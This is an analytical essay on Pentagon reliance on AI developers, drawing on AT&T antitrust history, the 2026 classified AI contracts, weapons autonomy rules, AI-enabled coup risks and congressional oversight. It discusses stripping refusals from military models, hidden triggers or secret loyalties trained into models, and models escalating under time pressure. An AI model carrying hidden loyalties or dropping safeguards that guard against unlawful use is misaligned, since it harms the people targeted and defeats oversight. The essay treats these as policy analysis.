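
In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress let President Wilson take over the country's telephones, and he put them under the postmaster general, Albert Burleson. Bell's managers went on running the network. AT&T kept the 4.5% fee it took from its local companies' revenue, and its shareholders kept their dividends. Burleson raised charges, and in 1919 the Supreme Court ruled that the states couldn't stop him. The government returned the network that summer.

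The federal takeover protected AT&T by giving it higher rates, a secure income and relief from state regulators. In 1921 Congress also exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if a federal regulator approved them. But AT&T already dominated the industry before the war, so a year of federal control can't explain its monopoly.

By 1956 AT&T controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of telecommunications equipment, because Bell's local companies bought only from it. The Justice Department had sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the subsidiary into three competing companies.

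The Pentagon relied on Bell's research arm, Bell Labs, which had worked on radar during the Second World War, and on Bell's management of Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In early 1952 the Pentagon helped Bell get the lawsuit frozen because of the Korean War. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later told the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, in a letter AT&T had drafted, that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

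Under the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. Investors seem to have thought a settlement would be good for the company. AT&T's shares rose sharply relative to those of other large companies in early 1954, when Brownell was discussing a settlement with Bell's managers, and ended up about 11% ahead.

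The settlement drew "a firestorm of public criticism," according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. A House subcommittee blamed the settlement on Pentagon lobbying and Brownell's lack of interest in pursuing Bell. Stanley Barnes, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said instead that confining Bell to a regulated market was enough. Given the wartime freeze and the letter, the Pentagon's lobbying was probably an important cause, but it may not have been the only one.

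### What happened when Bell's patents became free

The settlement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, and left Bell's monopoly intact. Economists could therefore study the effect of free access to a dominant company's technology separately from the effect of a break-up. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counts how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. A citation usually means a new invention builds on an older one, although patent examiners add some citations.

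The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. They then compared the years before and after news of the likely settlement began to spread.

| Yearly citations by other companies, per 100 patents | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 17.9 | 13.5 | −4.4 |
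| Matched patents | 18.3 | 11.9 | −6.4 |

Citations fell in both groups because inventors cite old patents less. If citations to Bell's patents had fallen by 6.4, as in the other group, they would have ended at 11.5. They ended at 13.5, which is 17% higher.

Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, while large, old companies increased theirs by only about 6%. Four companies that already had licensing deals with Bell, including General Electric, showed no increase, which makes it less likely that the growing popularity of Bell's fields explains the increase elsewhere. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping independent chipmakers get started.

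In telephone equipment, however, the researchers found no increase. Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so a rival that could use Bell's patents for free still had hardly any customers. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues also found a lasting rise in innovation, but again only outside telecommunications.

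If a government made a developer publish its weights, start-ups in medicine or education might benefit in much the same way as the chipmakers did. Competition on classified networks would change little, though, if the start-ups couldn't get access to them. The Pentagon is still more open to outside suppliers than Bell's local companies were, because it doesn't own an AI developer.

### The Pentagon's case against breaking up AT&T

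The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), an Army colonel's account, describes how the Pentagon tried to stop the case after President Reagan took office. In February 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the attorney general not to accept a break-up that would disrupt the network used to command nuclear weapons. In April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, asked for the whole case to be dropped. William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, told reporters that he did not intend to "fold up my tent and go away".

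The Pentagon then produced a study arguing that a break-up would have a "lethal long-term effect" on the nation's ability to rely on the network, and AT&T offered it as evidence at the trial. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* (1981), Judge Harold Greene of the US District Court for the District of Columbia examined how officials had written the study. They had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts, and nobody at the responsible agency seemed able to check them. AT&T was also the only company they invited to comment on the draft.

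Greene admitted the study because the Pentagon had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one. He criticised the officials but did not fault AT&T for helping. The Pentagon could easily come to rely on AI developers in the same way. Its 2025 contracts already make developers its advisers on AI, so if it ever defends a merger between AI suppliers, much of its technical argument may come from those developers.

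In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies. It kept Western Electric and Bell Labs and gained the right to enter the computer business. The Pentagon secured a requirement that the local companies set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. After the break-up, telecommunications patents by American inventors rose by 19%, and the increase came from companies outside the old Bell System.

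The Pentagon helped save Bell in the 1950s but could only influence the terms of the break-up in 1982. Baxter was much more determined than Brownell, and the country was at war in 1952 but not in 1981, but two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more.

### The defence mergers after 1993

The Pentagon has also encouraged companies to merge. In 1993 William Perry, the deputy defense secretary, told the heads of the main contractors at a dinner, now nicknamed "the last supper", to combine because budget cuts would leave too little work for them all. Four large mergers had taken place by 1997, including Lockheed's with Martin Marietta and Boeing's with McDonnell Douglas.

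According to a 2022 Pentagon report summarised in OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security Risk*, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to 5, and three sources supplied 90% of missiles. The military market as a whole was less concentrated than these figures imply. In *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2020) calculate that the five largest contractors' share of all Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000.

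Carril and Duggan studied 97 categories of goods and services between 1985 and 2001. A merger affects a market more if both companies already sell a lot in it, so they used the companies' earlier market shares to predict how much more concentrated each market would become. They measured concentration by squaring every company's share and adding the results. If two companies with 10% of a market each merge, their contribution to the total rises from 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to 0.2² = 0.04.

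A merger of that size increased the share of money that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by an estimated 7 percentage points. It also increased the share spent through cost-plus contracts, by an estimated 5 points. These contracts pay the supplier's costs plus a fee, so the supplier has less reason to save money. But the authors found no significant rise in what the Pentagon paid for its major weapons. They think the Pentagon kept prices down because it was often the only customer.

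The main dataset doesn't include quantities, so it can't be used to calculate the price of each item. The study also excludes classified contracts, which made up about 1.4% of the total. That omission is small for a study of aircraft and missiles, but classified work matters far more for AI.

The reassuring finding on cost may not apply to AI either. The Pentagon is a tiny customer for the largest developers, so it can't restrain their prices by threatening to buy less. When SpaceX charged five times as much for military satellite terminals during the Iran war, the Pentagon paid. But shrinking budgets drove the mergers of the 1990s, while demand for AI is growing quickly. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that newer defence technology companies are already heading towards consolidation as the old contractors did, although its author works for a firm that advises small businesses on selling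 to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon sometimes opposes mergers. In 1998 it supported the Justice Department's challenge to a merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the companies then abandoned. In the 2022 report, it promised to support antitrust investigations when a merger "threatens DoD interests" (quoted in the law blog Inside Government Contracts, 2022). Officials seem to want fewer suppliers when they fear that some will go bankrupt, but more when they fear depending on the few that would remain.

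### Eight suppliers on classified networks

Dependence was the main worry in 2026. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and added Oracle later that day. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that the agreements allow "lawful operational use" on secret and top-secret networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) says some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or what it was paying.

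Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He gave two reasons: one partner had not wanted to work in the way the Pentagon wanted, a clear reference to Anthropic, and a sole supplier might fall behind. He said he had looked for open and proprietary models, as well as infrastructure companies, to ensure "diversity of supply".

The list makes the market look more competitive than it is. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are known mainly as suppliers of closed frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are more important as cloud companies, and Nvidia as a chipmaker. Some suppliers also have financial ties, such as Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI and Nvidia's backing of Reflection. Concentration by Carril and Duggan's measure would be 0.125 with eight companies of equal size and 0.33 with three.

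Still, Anthropic had been the only frontier developer on these networks, so having three is a big improvement. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the expansion "long overdue" and said that Anthropic had "paved the way" for the others. The Pentagon would have had four such developers if it had not excluded Anthropic, a strong competitor.

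### Competition over safeguards

Developers can compete for military work on price, speed and accuracy, but probably not on stricter limits on use. If every other supplier accepts lawful operational use, a developer that insists on a further restriction offers the Pentagon less.

The contracts may not be identical. OpenAI has published some restrictions from its February agreement, while most of the other companies' classified terms are secret. Even if the terms differ, developers are unlikely to compete to be the most careful, because the government would have to reward that care as their customer, and it has said it doesn't want suppliers to restrict lawful use.

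Developers face similar pressure to weaken trained refusals. When the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September, it noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A rival that read the ruling would have good reason to remove refusals from its own military model. Suppose one model refuses 3% of lawful requests and an otherwise equal one refuses 1%. Even if some of the first model's refusals would have prevented mistakes, the Pentagon will probably prefer the second, because users notice every refusal but may never learn that one prevented a mistake.

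Competition could still improve the safeguards that soldiers want. No commander benefits from a model that confuses a clinic with a barracks, so developers could compete to build models that cite sources, indicate uncertainty or keep better records. Kahn expects people who compare several models to start noticing that they don't all work the same way. She also wants users trained against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Comparing answers should catch some errors, but not those that all the models share because their developers used similar training data.

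The largest developers earn nearly all their revenue from customers outside the military, including hospitals and banks that may pay for a model with safeguards. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep safeguards in their public products while offering the Pentagon a version with fewer.

### Cooperation under section 708

Developers could agree on common safeguards, but competitors that jointly set their terms of sale may break antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence if they cooperate under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement.

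The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials can then invite companies to draw up an agreement. Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsoring official must certify that it is necessary, and the attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. A company can use the agreement as a defence in an antitrust suit if it proves that it followed the agreement, but it loses the defence if it acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

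The government used such an agreement in 1951, when American oil companies coordinated supplies after Iran nationalised its oil industry. In 2020 FEMA, the disaster agency, sponsored another for medical supplies during the pandemic.

A similar agreement could let AI developers share warnings about attempts to steal model weights, set common tests for military models or provide each other with spare computing capacity. Suppose an attack destroyed the data centre that ran one developer's military model, and two rivals took over its work for three months. The rivals would have to disclose their capacity and divide the customers between them, which would ordinarily look like a cartel.

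This kind of cooperation could also strengthen the companies that take part, because they would learn about each other's capacity and plans while a start-up outside the agreement would not. The attorney general's review offers some protection, but the attorney general works for the president who wants the agreement.

Section 708 wouldn't help developers jointly refuse an any-lawful-use term, because the government wouldn't sponsor a refusal. It might cover a joint slowdown of the kind Anthropic's Amodei called for in September, if the president found that uncontrolled AI development threatened national defence. The government would therefore decide which safety measures developers could agree on with antitrust protection. No such agreement among frontier developers is publicly known.

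### Open-weight models as an alternative

The Pentagon can depend less on developers by using open-weight models, because it would keep its copy of a model whatever the developer did. Any cleared company could run or adapt the model, so several could bid for the work. In May, Michael described open source as a new effort for the Pentagon.

Finding a good enough model is harder. Grogan claimed in March that open models had reached the frontier, but by December the best ones were some months behind and were still Chinese. The Pentagon could run a Chinese model on an isolated network but couldn't rule out hidden triggers. That lag matters little for translation or travel forms, but much more for finding flaws in an enemy's software before the enemy fixes them.

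Grogan also argues that frontier training has become cheap, citing a reported cost of less than $6 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. That figure covers the final training run of R1's base model. It leaves out research, failed experiments and chip purchases, so a new American developer would need far more.

Open weights would free the Pentagon from a developer's objections more completely than any contract could, because anyone with the skill can retrain an open model to remove its refusals.

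Competition would then shift to the companies that run and adapt the models. Those companies would still face the entry costs of classified work and would probably need a connection to Palantir's Maven system. As with Bell's patents, free technology would help newcomers only if they could reach the customer. Palantir and the cloud companies might benefit more from a free model than any new developer would.

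## Who should control wartime use, and what limits them

If the Pentagon runs open-weight models on its own machines, no developer can object to how it uses them. Whether that is good depends on who should set the limits on AI in war and who else could enforce them.

### The case for elected control

A president answers to voters and Congress for how the country fights, while a developer's chief executive answers to a board and investors. If a strike kills the wrong people, citizens can punish the politicians responsible but have no vote on the company whose usage policy shaped the decision. Hegseth and Michael have made this argument for the Pentagon, and Wei and Shu develop the theory behind it more fully. Wei and Shu want the state to control which model outputs may inform an action, which version runs, what it refuses, what records are kept and who gives final approval. In their view,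 an officer can approve every strike and still lack real control if a supplier has determined the options. For example, a model that never suggests attacks near hospitals might leave a commander unaware of a rocket launcher parked beside one.

Commanders also need to know before a battle what their tools will do. In 2022 Elon Musk, who was unelected, refused to provide Starlink coverage near Sevastopol because he judged that it risked nuclear war, and Ukraine had nobody to appeal to. He may have judged the risk correctly, but that is a lot of power for a supplier to have.

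This argument is strongest against a supplier that changes or withdraws a product during a campaign. It is weaker against one that states its limits before the contract is signed, because the customer can plan around them or buy something else. The national security memorandum that President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, addresses the first case, which is the more serious danger. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. A developer could accept that term and still refuse to let its model select targets.

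### The case for a developer's limits

Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), defends Anthropic's restrictions partly on the grounds that American companies may normally set terms for their own products. The Pentagon can reply that customers may reject those terms. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the normal response to an irreconcilable dispute would be to cancel the contract. Freedom of contract therefore protects a developer from punishment for refusing, but it doesn't oblige the government to buy.

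Amodei's argument about reliability is harder to answer. A developer has usually tested its model far more than any customer has, and some failures matter in war. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) cites research suggesting that models acting as military decision-makers tend to escalate rapidly under time pressure. The Pentagon could answer that it knows far more about war and can test the models itself. But its 2027 budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

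Amodei also argues that existing law doesn't anticipate what AI makes possible. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, accepts that this is a problem but rejects his solution. She argues that Congress should set the legal boundaries of war and surveillance, rather than a company's terms of service. She also doubts that such terms work. OpenAI has said it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, and Duffy points out that this is its only means of enforcement. The June memorandum could weaken even that if officials apply it to OpenAI's contract, because OpenAI might then need the government's permission to leave.

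Conner also thinks that usage policies are unlikely to restrain a government and wants Congress to write prohibited uses into law. He and Duffy are probably right about where the limits should come from. The argument that the elected government should decide supports a statute better than it supports a defense secretary's memo, but Congress has so far left most of the decisions to the secretary. Until Congress acts, a developer that openly refuses some uses seems to do little harm to democracy as long as the government can buy from someone else, whereas a developer that secretly altered a model to enforce its views would do a great deal of harm.

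### Buying and analysing personal data

The phrase "any lawful use" excludes only what some law already forbids. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police usually need one to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. The Court didn't decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker. A 1986 law restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government but doesn't cover most brokers, which often get their data from phone apps.

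The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to do so. Its staff needed special permission to search the American part of the data, and had received it five times in two and a half years. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never passed the bill.

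Other rules apply once an agency has the data. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts records of how Americans exercise their right to free speech, with an exception for law enforcement. Pentagon rules govern how intelligence units keep and search information about Americans. But these rules were written when the number of analysts limited how much an agency could learn.

Suppose a military intelligence unit lawfully buys location data on a million phones to look for foreign agents. An analyst needs half an hour to work out where one phone's owner lives, works and worships. Doing this for every phone would take 250 analysts a full year, so the unit would examine only the people it had some reason to suspect. A model could profile all million within days. Each purchase and search might be lawful, but no judge would have approved the profiling, and the people profiled would probably never find out.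 A court might eventually extend *Carpenter* to cover such profiling, but someone would first have to discover it and sue.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the Pentagon's main rules for autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, although software may find and rank them first.

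Three senior officials must ordinarily approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before the armed forces field it. They check that it allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that lawyers have reviewed it, and that it has undergone realistic testing or there is a plan for such testing. The weapon must also be designed to stop, or prompt an operator for more input, if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended.

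The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Its central phrase is also vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic complained that the 2023 version, like the 2012 original, doesn't explain what level of human judgment is appropriate. Some vagueness is reasonable, since a ship shooting down missiles needs less human judgment per shot than a drone hunting people in a city, but the vagueness also makes the rule hard to break.

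Several kinds of system are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or drones against incoming missiles and other objects. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or software that isn't part of a weapon, so it probably wouldn't apply to a language model that suggests targets inside Maven, even though the model's mistakes could kill people. In an urgent case, the deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the directive's separate testing requirements.

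In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of autonomous weapons, which covers weapons that select targets by themselves. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

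Suppose a commander sends 50 armed drones over a stretch of desert with orders to destroy rocket launchers. In tests, the drones mistook a lorry for a launcher once in every 100 attacks. The law of war requires the commander to take feasible precautions and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If few civilians live there, the commander could lawfully accept that error rate. But nobody would check each target before a drone attacked it, and most people probably imagine such a check when officials say that humans remain in control.

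Human approval can also be a weak check when reviewers have little time. One officer checking the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the war with Iran would have had about 86 seconds for each, while ten officers splitting them would have had about 14 minutes. Staff had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance. Both arrangements would keep a human in the loop, but only the second leaves much time to notice an outdated file.

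The directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. Trump's June memorandum ordered a rewrite within 90 days. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that he worried a rapid update could shorten testing and reduce human judgment. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) listed six questions for Hegseth to answer by June 26, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says the more basic problem is that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December.

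### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a more extreme danger than a badly chosen target, which is a coup carried out with the help of AI. People trying to seize or keep power illegally have needed help from many soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours.

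Advanced AI could do much of the work that these people do now. The paper considers systems that surpass human experts at things like strategy, weapons design and hacking. It warns of three situations in particular: leaders could make such systems loyal to themselves, someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, or a small group could get exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

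Replacing people with AI that always obeys can make an illegal order more likely to succeed. If a president needs ten units to carry out the order, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing, all ten will obey only about 3% of the time. If AI takes over the work of seven units, the chance of success rises to 34%. Training the AI to refuse illegal orders would help, but copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If all seven copies acted alike and had a 30% chance of refusing, they would add only as much protection as one human unit, and the chance of success would fall only to 24%. Soldiers don't decide independently either, since they watch what others do.

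The first premise, that AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, is not true yet. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty service members, and no model can patrol a city. But the Pentagon clearly wants more automation. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that the proposed command would be the military's 12th combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued two months after Hegseth's proposal. A new command doesn't show that machines can replace soldiers, although intelligence analysts and cyber operators may be easier to replace than infantry.

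The second premise, that the AI would obey, looks more plausible if the executive and a developer work closely together. The president already commands the armed forces, the developer can remove a model's refusals, and classification can hide what they have done. Even if nobody plans a coup, officials might ask for fewer refusals to save time, and years later the same model could help a different president carry out an illegal order. American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but a contract term allowing any lawful use doesn't enable a model to recognise such orders.

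Exclusive access is harder to judge. The Pentagon has eight suppliers on classified networks, so officials could use other models to check one developer's work. This makes it less likely that a developer could control the armed forces through a hidden loyalty in its model. But several suppliers offer less protection against the executive, because if one developer's model refuses an illegal order, officials can try another's.

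Developers without government oversight would be dangerous for different reasons. A developer has no army, so to seize power it would probably have to corrupt models that the armed forces already use, or build something far more powerful than anything the state had. The Pentagon's fear of model poisoning concerns the first possibility. Government access can reduce the risk of a coup as well as increase it, because officials who can't examine frontier models are unlikely to discover hidden loyalties in them.

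For now, a close alliance seems the greater risk because it would combine technical skill with legal authority and existing weapons. That could change if a developer's unreleased models got far ahead of everyone else's. The events of 2026 also look more like a series of disputes than a close alliance, and coups are rare in long-established democracies. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training models not to assist coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to the strongest capabilities. These measures would help against either danger.

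### What each check can see and stop

| Who | What they can see during a war | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | What officials disclose, plus what it can obtain by subpoena | Funding and particular uses, if it can pass a law |
| Courts | Evidence in a case that someone has the right to bring | A particular act, often months later |
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all Pentagon records, unless the secretary blocks an inquiry | Nothing directly |
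| Developer | Very little on classified networks | Its next model, and sometimes a service it hosts |
| Developer's staff | Their own work, and some military use if they have clearances | Their own participation |
| Military officers | The operations they take part in | Their own participation in a clearly unlawful order |

Officers see the most, which is one reason replacing them matters so much. The institutions with the most power to change policy generally learn about a use later than they do.

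### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Congress already gets some information about autonomous weapons. Earlier defence authorization acts require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 act would go further. Liang reports that it would write the directive's review process into law and require that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The bill would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military from using AI to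 track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.

These provisions have support from both parties. They largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The text also takes substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's bill aims to keep people in charge of lethal force. But the committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to use more of this technology. The text's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills, and the text doesn't define "appropriate" human judgment in any detail.

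The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It passed 216–212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The week before, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's bill because they opposed the war in Iran, which delayed limits on military AI that their party had largely written. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's version.

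In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to report who can access their model weights, how they secure them, and any "concerning" behaviour, such as evading safeguards or acting without instructions. They would confirm the information at least every 90 days and report serious incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and important flaws within seven days.

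Under the bill, the Pentagon would learn more about developers, but Congress wouldn't learn much about how the Pentagon uses their models. A developer that discovered its model confused old and new intelligence files might have to report the flaw within a week, but nobody would have to tell Congress which strikes had relied on that model. The $100 million threshold could also exclude a start-up with a smaller contract, even if its model had an equally dangerous flaw.

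Congress can also refuse to fund a military use of AI, but lawmakers are reluctant to cut off money while troops are fighting. Subpoenas may be more practical. From January, the new Democratic majority in the House can use them to demand contracts and testimony without Republican votes, although officials can resist and the process can take months.

### Courts and the inspector general

A court can order the government to stop, but only if someone with legal standing sues. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their communications. The million phone owners would have the same difficulty. A developer can more easily sue when the government punishes it, as Anthropic did, but such a suit only indirectly protects the people the developer's restrictions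 were supposed to help.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate without anyone filing a lawsuit and can demand nearly any department record. The defense secretary may block an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence on national security grounds, but Congress must then get an explanation. The inspector general is also vulnerable to dismissal by the president. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

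The inspector general's office can still embarrass a defense secretary, but its investigations are slow. In March 2025 Hegseth shared details of forthcoming strikes in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The office concluded that he had created a risk to the mission and its pilots, but it did not publish its report until December. In a similar inquiry into a targeting model, investigators could find a serious fault, but the war might have ended by then.

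### Employee protest

More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven in the spring of 2018, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it wouldn't renew the contract, which ran until 2019, and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's policy, but Maven continued without the company. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025.

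In late February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. The letter warned that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in. This was a sensible response to the prisoner's dilemma among developers, because it let employees at rival companies publicly show one another their position. But they couldn't bind their employers, and both companies made classified agreements anyway. OpenAI soon tightened its surveillance terms, though much of the criticism behind that change came from outside the company.

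Employee protest is least useful once a model is on a classified network, since most employees can't see how it's used there. Those with clearances can't discuss it publicly, but federal law protects many contractor employees who report illegal conduct to an inspector general or Congress. One report could matter more than a petition with thousands of signatures, because it would give investigators something specific to look for.

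### Dividing control over a model

Wei and Shu propose that the government run its own software around replaceable commercial models. This software would choose a model for each task, apply checks, keep logs and require a person to authorise any consequential action. Companies would largely lose their veto over government use, since officials could switch models without rebuilding the system. But the government would also control the logs and limits that are supposed to check its own conduct.

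Congress could divide control further by requiring the Pentagon, the developer and the inspector general all to approve any change to a model's refusals on domestic surveillance. The armed forces already have a similar rule requiring two people to act together for some tasks involving nuclear weapons. The inspector general could also hold a copy of the usage logs that the Pentagon couldn't delete.

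Such a rule would be dangerous if a commander had to wait for three signatures during a missile attack. Most domestic surveillance isn't that urgent, so Congress could start there and rely on faster checks on the battlefield, such as testing before deployment and an officer's power to stop a weapon. The Pentagon could still evade the rule by using an open-weight model, unless the rule covered every model used for domestic surveillance, whoever made it.
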